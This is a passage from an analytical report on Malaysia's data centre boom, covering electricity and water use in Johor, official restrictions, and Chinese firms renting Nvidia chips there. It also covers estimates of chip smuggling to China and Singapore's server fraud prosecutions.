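MIDA's release for 2026 does not break down its data centre figures by state. Across all industries, Johor received RM59.4 billion of approvals in the first half of the year, behind Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, which received RM70 billion. Johor still dominates Malaysia's operating data centre capacity, but a growing share of new investment may be going elsewhere.

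### Electricity and water

Data centres in Malaysia have reserved far more electricity than they use. In December 2024, 38 projects had supply agreements for up to 5,900 MW but were drawing 405 MW, according to TechRepublic. Applications had passed 11,000 MW, equivalent to about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. The utility has to plan for the power it has promised, even if the data centres never use it. Operators in Johor must now use a minimum amount of the power they have reserved.

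W.Media's *Johor DCs could account for 40 percent of state electricity demand* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that puts the maximum demand of Johor's data centres at 3,800 MW. The whole state currently uses 2,600 MW, so the estimate must refer to future demand. Johor's power stations have a capacity of 6,800 MW, enough for the near term, but substations and connection points are in short supply around the Sedenak and Nusajaya technology parks, where developers most want to build. Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to take about 40% of the state's electricity by 2035, around the time that 2,100 MW of coal-fired plant in Johor retires.

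On 20 November 2026 Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state councillor responsible for infrastructure, told Johor's assembly that the 19 operating data centres had asked for 73.088 million litres of treated water a day. The state had approved 21.277 million litres, or 1.05% of its treated water output, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026). Operators that need more for cooling must get it from another supplier, Johor Special Water, according to Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026).

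The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026) described the water allocated to data centres as water used, but actual consumption could differ. AMRO estimates that 100 MW of data centres need about 4.2 million litres a day. At that rate, Johor's 1,110 MW would need nearly 47 million, more than twice what the state approved. Some halls may be partly empty, and some operators use other methods. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters that its Johor site runs entirely on treated wastewater.

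The present share is also a poor guide to the future. If developers complete everything in Cushman & Wakefield's count and get water at today's rate, data centres would take about 4% of Johor's current water output. At AMRO's rate they would take nearly 9%. Knight Frank's larger pipeline would more than double both figures.

Fazli rejected claims that data centres were draining six dams where levels had fallen. He blamed drought and El Niño, and said that all 19 centres get their water from two treatment plants on the Johor River. That answers the claim about the dams, although drought lowers rivers too. By his own figures, leaks are probably a much bigger problem than data centres. Households and industry use 1,539 million of the 2,034 million litres that Johor produces each day. The remaining 495 million litres is 23 times the data centres' allocation, and much of it presumably leaks away.

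Sources disagree about whether Malaysia is short of water. AMRO ranks its water stress among the lowest in the region, while Chandler calls it one of the most water-stressed countries in the world and cites a national regulator's warning of widespread shortages within five years. The regulator blamed climate change and ageing infrastructure, and bad enough pipes can leave even a country with plenty of rain short of treated water.

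### Restrictions, protests and how fast officials acted

Malaysian officials began to restrict data centres well before anyone protested against them:

- On 29 April 2024 Johor formed a committee of 20 agencies to review each project's power and water needs before the developer could seek planning permission.
- Between June and October 2024 developers submitted a batch of applications of which Johor rejected about 30%, mostly because the developers had not shown that they would use resources sustainably, according to AMRO.
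- In November 2024 the federal government approved planning guidelines that limit data centres to commercial and industrial areas and require buffer zones near homes. Efficiency guidelines followed in December.
- In February 2025 it formed the task force, which now clears only projects with secured power and water, and in July 2025 it announced an overall framework for new and expanded sites.
- In late 2025 Johor banned two categories of data centre that need up to 50 million litres of water a day.
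- On 1 February 2026 a new environmental rating tool was due to apply to all registered projects, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

AMRO (2026) says that in February 2026 Malaysia began restricting data centres not meant for AI. But Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that month that the government had already been limiting approvals for these centres for roughly one to two years, according to TechRepublic. By his account, the policy began in 2024 or 2025, before it was announced.

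Resistance in southern Johor escalated in February 2026 into protests over a data centre complex, which Reuters called the first of their kind in Malaysia. By November, residents of Iskandar Puteri were complaining of noise, high-voltage pylons and falling property values, and some were thinking of selling their homes, according to AsiaOne's *Johor's data centre surge unsettles Iskandar Puteri residents, some consider selling homes* (2026).

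It is hard to tell how much the data centres have hurt house prices. One owner put up for sale a terraced house that had cost about RM1 million, but Johor also had thousands of unsold completed homes, as EconoTimes' *Johor Homeowner Raises Resale Concern Over Nearby Data-Center Work* (2026) noted. State records listed 65 data centre projects in May, counted by plot of land. Only 19 centres were operating in November, so residents can expect a lot more construction.

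Politicians responded to the unrest mainly with assurances. In July 2026 MITI promised to approve projects only where power and water were sufficient (The Star, *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are*, 2026). In October the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained that state governments sometimes "get excited" and promise investors water without checking how much they have. He could only urge caution, because water is a state matter (Alhadjri, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*, 2026). On 27 November Johor's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said the state would not sacrifice residents' welfare to attract investment (Berita Harian, *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan*, 2026).

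Johor's first known rejections came within about six months of the creation of its review committee. Malaysia took more than six years to pass the Strategic Trade Act after the United States began asking for help. The comparison is a little unfair, because Johor needed no new law. It already controlled planning permission and water, and developers had to apply for both. Officials also had their own reasons to act, since a shortage would affect local voters. The six months are counted from the committee's creation because the pressure for this kind of rule has no clear starting date.

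The restrictions have made developers choosier about sites but haven't stopped the boom. Capacity under construction in Johor nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, from 315 to 602 MW, and the federal task force had received more than 40 applications for the year by mid-September, according to The Star's *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026).

*Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025), a Reuters report published in The Star, linked the curbs to AI chips as early as September 2025. Slower growth would leave less data centre capacity for all companies, including Chinese ones. But Malaysia gives AI projects priority over ordinary data centres, so its domestic rules also direct scarce electricity to the sites most likely to hold controlled chips.

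Some demand is moving to Johor's neighbours. Thailand had 859 MW under construction in the first half of 2026, compared with Malaysia's 1,039 MW, and the property firm Savills reports more enquiries about large sites in Thailand. Firmus Technologies is planning a 360 MW data centre with Nvidia chips on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore. Singapore has 1,118 MW in operation, with 4.9% of its space vacant. Bangkok's vacancy rate is 23.3%, so it has room for customers who can't find space in Johor.

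### What Malaysia gets out of it

AMRO estimates that Malaysia captures only about 30% of the value added from capital spending on data centres, mostly through construction work and materials such as cement and steel. Foreign manufacturers supply most of the servers, generators and network equipment. The local share of value added is higher for operating expenses, at about 70%, but most of that is rent and utility bills.

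Data centres also need few people. Most sites have 30 to 50 permanent staff, according to AMRO. The government expects the 27 projects approved since February 2025 to create 4,053 jobs, 3,523 of them highly skilled (Sumali, 2026, *Pelaburan pusat data RM225.97 bilion dijangka jana 4,053 pekerjaan*). That is about RM56 million of investment per job, compared with less than RM1 million for the manufacturing projects that Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026.

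Officials justify the data centres more by economic growth and the businesses that may develop around them. MIDA projected that they would contribute RM14.1 billion to the economy in 2025, less than 1% of national output, according to TechNode Global. Data centres probably also contributed to growth in the second quarter of 2026, when services grew by 5.9% and construction by 6.5%, according to central bank data. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that their effect is now visible in the national accounts, though finance also contributed to the growth in services, and other building work to the growth in construction. MIDA says the task force favours operators who support local suppliers.

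AMRO accepts part of this argument, agreeing that Malaysia can export computing services from its data centres and that maintenance and repairs create work for outside contractors. Its doubts apply most strongly to the approval figures, because much of the announced RM95.8 billion will be spent on imported equipment. The official argument becomes stronger once the data centres are full and their operators are paying for power, but that depends on having customers, some of whom are Chinese.

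Even officials who want the investment have asked for better terms. Selangor now seeks 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems, and Ng Sze Han, the state's investment councillor, told Reuters that data centres had historically brought "limited spillover to the local economy". The Star's commentary *Data centre missteps?* (August 2026) asked whether welcoming data centres had been one of the government's worst decisions on foreign investment.

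In *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, a study for the ISEAS research institute in Singapore, Chai (2026) writes that data centres have gone from coveted investments to "risk assets". This is partly because of water and power, and partly because Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese facilities, which exposes it to transhipment scandals and possible American trade action. Neither AMRO's estimates of value added nor MIDA's approval figures measure that risk.

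## Chinese companies as customers of Malaysian data centres, 2022 to 2026

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the best-documented Chinese customer of Malaysia's data centres. It rents space and power from an operator that grew out of a Chinese company. It also rents AI chips from a Singaporean firm that owns them, which lets ByteDance use chips it couldn't buy itself.

### Operators with Chinese origins

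At the end of 2024, two operators with Chinese origins ran about 61% of Malaysia's built capacity. DCD's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025) puts Bridge Data Centres at 32% and DayOne at 29%, with AirTrunk third at 13%.

DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data centre company that acquired a site in Johor's Nusajaya Tech Park in 2021. DayOne became a separate group under its present name in January 2025, with headquarters in Singapore, and filed for a US stock market listing in October 2026 (Young and Loke, 2026, *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO*). GDS's stake has fallen from 52.7% to 19.4%, according to a summary of the filing by the Chinese technology site 智东西, *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). TechNode Global reported that the largest shareholders are now the investment firms Coatue and Hillhouse. In October 2025, DCD described Bridge as a subsidiary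 of ChinData, which is backed by the American private equity firm Bain Capital.

The US licence requirement for AI chips depended on where the buyer was headquartered. An operator that sells only space, power and cooling doesn't buy the chips, so its ownership didn't determine whether a licence was needed.

One customer provided nearly 70% of the data centre operator DayOne's revenue in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. DayOne's filing describes the customer only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, but The Information identified it as ByteDance. DayOne's contracts usually run for 10 to 15 years, and customers pay for the capacity whether they use it or not. Customers install and run their own servers. DayOne can measure how much power a hall draws, and the cooling requirements must give it some idea of what is inside, but it doesn't need to know what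 the servers are doing.

DayOne's second-largest customer is the American company Oracle, which accounted for about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. DCD reports that DayOne has partnered with Oracle to serve ByteDance. ByteDance may therefore also be the end user of some of the capacity that Oracle leases.

### One cluster, from chip maker to end user

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States does not allow into China. Press reports and the companies' own statements describe the chain as follows:

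1. Nvidia designs the chips. It told Reuters that its teams review all cloud partners before approving them to receive its products, according to Tanna and Christy.
2. Aivres builds servers around the chips and sells them. The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports* names it as the supplier of about 500 systems, which works out at 72 chips each. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion.
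3. Aolani Cloud buys the systems, and Tom's Hardware reported that it would formally own and operate them. Investors including K3 Ventures, a Singaporean venture capital firm, set Aolani up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.
4. A data centre operator supplies the building and its power. Aolani seems to be a tenant, at least in its newer sites. In October 2026 it signed letters of intent to take up another 500 MW at several Malaysian sites from the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026).
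5. ByteDance pays for the computing power. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them.

ByteDance had been leasing H100 servers from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025. Under the new plan, Aolani would buy roughly 25 times as much hardware as the approximately $100 million worth it had in operation at the time. A company of that size can't fund such a purchase itself, and any lender would want to see a long contract with a customer like ByteDance. In September 2026 Aolani (2026) announced a collaboration with Nvidia that it said would make financing available through revenue sharing and credit support. Aolani may legally own the servers while others carry much of the financial risk.

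It isn't clear how much of the ByteDance cluster exists. Aolani announced in September that it would add 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to just over 48,000. Without those 22,000, the total is about 26,000, roughly 10,000 fewer than the 36,000 in the March report. The plan may have shrunk, or the 22,000 may include some of ByteDance's chips.

### Why Chinese companies rented, and why it was thought lawful

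No company headquartered in China buys a chip at any step in this chain, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that selling computing power is not an export. Nvidia said the export rules "by design" allow cloud companies to operate outside controlled countries.

The agency's position began as a reply to a single inquiry, so "by design" overstates how deliberate it was. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) calls the practice a loophole. American officials knew about the problem by 2024, when they told G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese firms or lose both its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. According to The Decoder, they feared that Chinese companies would use restricted hardware through third parties even if it never reached China. Even so, they set no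 general limit on remote access until November 2026.

Chinese companies had good reasons to rent chips rather than buy them. In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export policy for the older H200 but not for Blackwell, and even the H200 was hard to get. Reuters reported in February that the United States was willing to let ByteDance buy the H200, but that Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions on its use.

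Smuggled chips were available but expensive. In November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million for a "rack" of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. This is very unlikely to mean a full 72-chip system, because the B200 systems for Malaysia would cost about $5 million each through legal channels. If it means a server with eight chips, the price is $350,000 a chip, compared with about $70,000 in Malaysia. Companies that rent chips also avoid the legal risk of smuggling and get technicians who can openly ask the manufacturer for support.

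ByteDance's international business gave it a further reason to rent abroad. It earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, runs more than a dozen AI apps and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. It planned to use the Malaysian chips for research outside China and to meet global customer demand. Even without export controls, ByteDance would probably have placed some of this computing in Southeast Asia, though a Singaporean start-up might not have owned it.

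Other Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives holding training data to Malaysia and trained their models there on Nvidia chips, according to a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that did not name the companies. One practical explanation is speed. Sending a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three months, while a flight from China takes a few hours. The finished model is much smaller than the training data, so it is easy to take home.

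American export rules did not generally forbid a Chinese customer from bringing its own data to someone else's machines for ordinary commercial training, so DCD's claim that this practice broke the rules is too strong for such cases. A company that secretly owned the servers through a Malaysian subsidiary would have been in a different legal position, and anonymous reports do not establish which kind of case this was.

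### Does half of Malaysia's capacity serve China?

About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to an industry estimate reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, The Straits Times, 13 November 2026). The article does not name the people behind the estimate or explain how they made it. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, so there is no official register to check it against. The estimate is presumably based on what people in the industry know or believe about one another's tenants.

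The total is plausible. Knight Frank estimated that Johor had about 80% of Malaysia's capacity at the end of 2024. If its share was the same in mid-2026, when Johor had 1,110 MW, Malaysia had about 1,390 MW.

The Chinese share is harder to check, but DayOne's figures allow a rough test. If ByteDance used 70% of DayOne's Malaysian capacity, matching its share of DayOne's revenue, and DayOne still had 29% of the market, ByteDance would use about 20% of the country's capacity through DayOne alone. For Chinese companies to use half, they would need another 30%. Bridge had only 32% of the market, so Chinese customers would have to fill almost all of its capacity or use a good deal elsewhere. Both are possible, since Alibaba and Tencent are also in Johor. But the test combines capacity from 2024 with later revenue from several countries, and a true share of 35 or 40% would fit about as well as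 50%.

It is also unclear whether "serves the Chinese market" refers to Chinese companies or to users in China. A TikTok server in Johor that sends videos to teenagers in Jakarta serves a Chinese company, but its users are in Indonesia.

The estimate measures megawatts rather than AI chips, which is the larger problem for export controls. By September 2026 ByteDance had committed to rent 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, for video services and online shopping. ByteDance was interested in the region before the rush for AI chips. GDS won an order from the company in 2020, and spending on TikTok's shopping service more than quadrupled in 2022. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* reported that ByteDance had an early budget of $350 million to build data centres in the region. Since late 2023 ByteDance would have needed a US licence to buy controlled chips for these halls. Most of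 the 838 MW is therefore presumably for ordinary computing, although some halls could hold AI servers owned by another company.

AI chips may need only a small part of the 700 MW said to serve the Chinese market. Aolani expects to run just over 48,000 chips on just over 100 MW, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. ByteDance's 36,000 chips would then use about 75 MW, close to the 80 MW that Aolani had committed to in Malaysia for 2026. That cluster, worth $2.5 billion, would take up about a tenth of the 700 MW. At that rate, the full 700 MW could run at most about 330,000 AI chips, and the real number is probably far lower.

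Another intermediary besides Aolani is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company now on the US trade blacklist. The subsidiary reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor site owned by the conglomerate YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Companies have little reason to announce such deals, so a list based on reports will be incomplete.

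The estimate is also a poor guide to the future. A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. This describes capacity that does not exist yet, so it does not confirm the first estimate. Malaysia had approved 117 data centres by November 2026, of which 55 were operating. Lee (2026) reports in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that two American companies, Microsoft and Google, are driving the next expansion of AI capacity in Malaysia. Chinese companies' share of the AI chips there could fall even as they use more chips.

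Investment statistics don't help much either, because they show where money comes from, not who uses the servers. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia across all industries, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each. DayOne and Aolani are both based in Singapore.

### Nvidia's limits on its cloud partners

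Nvidia knows more than the Malaysian government about where its chips go. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires cloud partners to provide some information about their customers. In November 2026 it also required them to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, citing five people who spoke to the Financial Times. The cap applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff told partners about it orally. Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny it when AFP asked.

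The rule is unwritten, so it is hard for outsiders to check, and reports differ on what it measures. The Financial Times account refers to services, while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to revenue. A later report describes the limit as half of a customer's chips. These measures can give quite different results. A provider might rent 60% of its chips to Chinese companies at a discount and still earn most of its revenue elsewhere. If the cap applies to the whole company, a provider might also fill a site in Johor with Chinese customers and balance them with American customers in another country.

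Nvidia's partners have to track how much of their business comes from Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. They may not always know which customers are Chinese, or may not want to know. In Norway, for example, ByteDance gained access to more than 2,000 B200 chips by renting from Nscale, a British cloud provider, through a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filing for a US listing did not directly mention ByteDance, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. A provider that counted customers by their place of registration could report Spring as Singaporean and easily meet the cap. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to ask for each customer's ultimate parent company and verify the answer.

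The cap also applies to ByteDance's share of Aolani's business, so the number of chips ByteDance can rent rises as Aolani grows. If ByteDance used 36,000 of Aolani's 48,000 chips, its share would be 75%, far above the limit. But Aolani plans to grow to as much as 580 MW in Malaysia by 2027. If other customers took up that growth, the same 36,000 chips would be about 13% of Aolani's business, and it could rent ByteDance many more without breaking the rule.

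Even so, the 49% cap seems to have hurt at least one provider. Udinmwen quotes the complaint that it "will definitely hurt business", which would be true only for a provider that gets, or expects to get, more than 49% of its business from Chinese companies. The companies that sell Nvidia's chips soon went further. After the US limit on remote access took effect on 19 November, they told cloud providers that they would not supply chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites a CNBC report based on two sources. A complete ban is easier to check than a percentage because a single Chinese customer proves a breach, but it does not stop customers from hiding their parent company.

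### Does the trade harm American security?

The argument that renting chips in Malaysia undermines US chip controls starts from the purpose of those controls. If the United States wants to limit how much advanced computing power Chinese companies have, it makes no difference to the resulting model whether the chips are in Johor or Beijing. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) describes the aim of the November 2026 rule as stopping Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, likewise spoke of the need to "close off indirect access". Renting also gave Chinese companies more access than official policy did. Washington was weighing H200 sales case by case while ByteDance arranged to use tens of thousands of better chips in Malaysia.

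The reported uses in Malaysia are commercial, including chatbots and video, and ByteDance's plans are not good evidence of military work. But research methods developed for one purpose can be used for another, and a server's owner is unlikely to know what a customer will do with a model after training it.

Nvidia made the opposing case when asked about the cap, saying "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide." It has also said that business from foreign cloud companies brings tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. On this view, Chinese engineers who rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, and their money goes to an American company instead of a Chinese competitor. Washington also keeps some control, because it can cut off access to a rented chip in Malaysia much more easily than to one in a Chinese data centre.

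Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but its argument about dependence could still be right. Beijing also seems to take dependence seriously, since in late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to support domestic suppliers. But the ban also weakens Nvidia's case, because it suggests that China will try to replace American chips whatever the United States allows. The threat of cutting off access is also limited, because it can stop a customer's next training run but can't take back a model the customer has already copied and taken home.

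The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on what Chinese companies would use if they couldn't rent. If Chinese chips were a good substitute, a ban would do these companies little harm, and Nvidia would lose a lot of business. The black-market price suggests that they are not a good substitute yet, since buyers would have little reason to pay $2.8 million for smuggled hardware if something nearly as good were on sale legally. After the November rule, thousands of B300s came up for resale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers. Rental prices for the chip fell by only about 7% in a month, which suggests that other customers want most of the computing power that Chinese companies can no longer rent. At least in the short run, the evidence supports the view that renting gave Chinese companies something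 valuable that they could not easily get elsewhere. A few weeks of prices can't test Nvidia's argument, which is about where Chinese developers will be in five or ten years.

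## Evidence of chips shipped on to China, and Singapore's first prosecutions, 2023 to 2026

Chinese buyers have also obtained AI chips through smugglers, some of whom allegedly sent them through Singapore and Malaysia. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant, American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, and the US government began asking whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through countries such as Singapore. That month, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and urged strict licensing for any country unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

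### Billing in Singapore and trade through Malaysia

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billing in one quarter of 2024, second only to the United States, according to Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026). This looked suspicious because Singapore had barely been approving new data centres and could not have installed a fifth of Nvidia's output.

The main explanation is that billing figures record where a customer receives the invoice, which may not be where the goods go. A multinational with a purchasing office in Singapore can pay there for servers shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan. On 18 February 2025, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue.

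That figure still allows for a lot of smuggling. Nvidia's revenue was about $130 billion in the financial year to January 2025, and 1% of that is $1.3 billion, more than three times the value of the server purchases that Singapore was about to prosecute. The minister's figure may not include those purchases, because the sellers were server makers such as Dell, which Nvidia may have billed outside Singapore.

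Malaysia's server imports were meanwhile rising sharply. Taiwan, where manufacturers build many of the servers, exported $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Johor's data centres were growing fast enough to explain a large increase, and buyers were also rushing to import servers before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Import figures don't show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

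Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from customs, while exporters in Malaysia have good reason to.

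Part of the $3.2 billion gap could have an innocent explanation. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold to China through Hong Kong could therefore count as Malaysian in China's figures but as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's. Explaining the whole gap this way would require a lot of such trade.

American prosecutors have described the same route in individual cases. In August 2025 they charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips. The shipments allegedly began almost three years earlier. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over servers worth more than $300 million that had allegedly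 gone to China through the same two countries.

### How many chips reached China

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS (2023)). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a much higher estimate for 2024, with a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers extrapolated from cases in the press, running a model many times with different assumptions. They also found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

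Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the period to the end of 2025 and estimates the flow in two ways. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one, according to its computing power.

The first method starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Court documents and investigative reporting describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted or that have gone missing. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second method starts with the black market in China. It multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the estimated number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives about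 700,000. Epoch AI's combined median is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Chips |
| ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | H100-equivalents |

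The three estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its black-market calculation on the CNAS method.

Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25% and considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible, which alone could change the total eightfold. Nearly nine-tenths of the 282,000 also comes from two cases. One is the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro, of which the US indictment explicitly places only $510 million in China. The other is an inference from chips apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singaporean company. If either case were much smaller than alleged, the first method's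 result would fall sharply.

The $3.2 billion trade gap provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate that 466,000 chips reached China in total. The manufacturers' server prices included in Epoch AI's case list work out at roughly $25,000 to $37,500 per chip. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 to 130,000 chips, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the estimated total. That share is plausible for one country, but it can't confirm the total.

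Later claims are higher. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported an analysts' estimate of up to 1.5 million chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips in six months of government records and considers its count almost certainly too low. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Erich Grunewald (2026), who worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

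Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's AI chips but about a third of China's computing power, which the controls are meant to limit. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (October 2026). That is not far off for the global stock, but it doesn't fit China's share.

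Chips sent to Malaysia may still be reaching China. Chinese financing records list an advanced Blackwell rack as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, and a second record names the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte in connection with a server at the same site. Gigabyte says Blackwell racks went to Malaysia under an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (December 2026). It isn't clear whether the equipment in the Chinese records was part of that shipment.

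### The Singapore server case

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The police were investigating 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day Singapore charged three men: Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia group of companies; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

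Prosecutors told a court on 13 March that the case involved $390 million of transactions (Reuters, *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*, 2025). Singapore Law Watch reported that about $250 million concerned Wei and Woon and $140 million concerned Li. Epoch AI estimates that these sums correspond to roughly 10,000 and 5,600 H100s. If those estimates are right, the whole case accounts for less than 6% of the publicly alleged diversion.

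More than a year passed before Singapore charged anyone else. On 2 April 2026 it charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, with conspiring to deceive Dell (Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026)). In July it brought further charges against all four people and charged companies for the first time: three in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life.

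The Singapore Police Force alleges in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) that, between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep its servers and lease them to others. He is also charged with fraudulent trading. The Edge Singapore reported in July 2026 that prosecutors had not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing.

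Police say that Wei put about S$38 million (US$29 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million, which they have barred him from selling. The alleged proceeds put towards the house equal more than a tenth of the $250 million of transactions.

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that their lawyers asked the authorities to take account of "regulatory flux" and said that the sales had to comply with rules in several countries. American chip rules did change in late 2023, just as the alleged fraud began. But the charges concern what the defendants told their suppliers about the end user, and a change in export rules would not affect whether those statements were true. The defence may do better to dispute what "end user" meant, since people in the industry could apply the term to a server's owner or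 to the customer renting it.

In November 2026 the police announced charges against a fifth person and two more companies (Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026)). Shi Bingzhe faces 41 charges over 917 servers that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If each server held eight chips, that is about 7,300 chips, or nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate for Aperia. If Aperia sold most of its servers, it would struggle to argue that it was their end user in either sense.

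By mid-November five people and six companies faced charges, and there was still no reported verdict, more than 20 months after the first arrests.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

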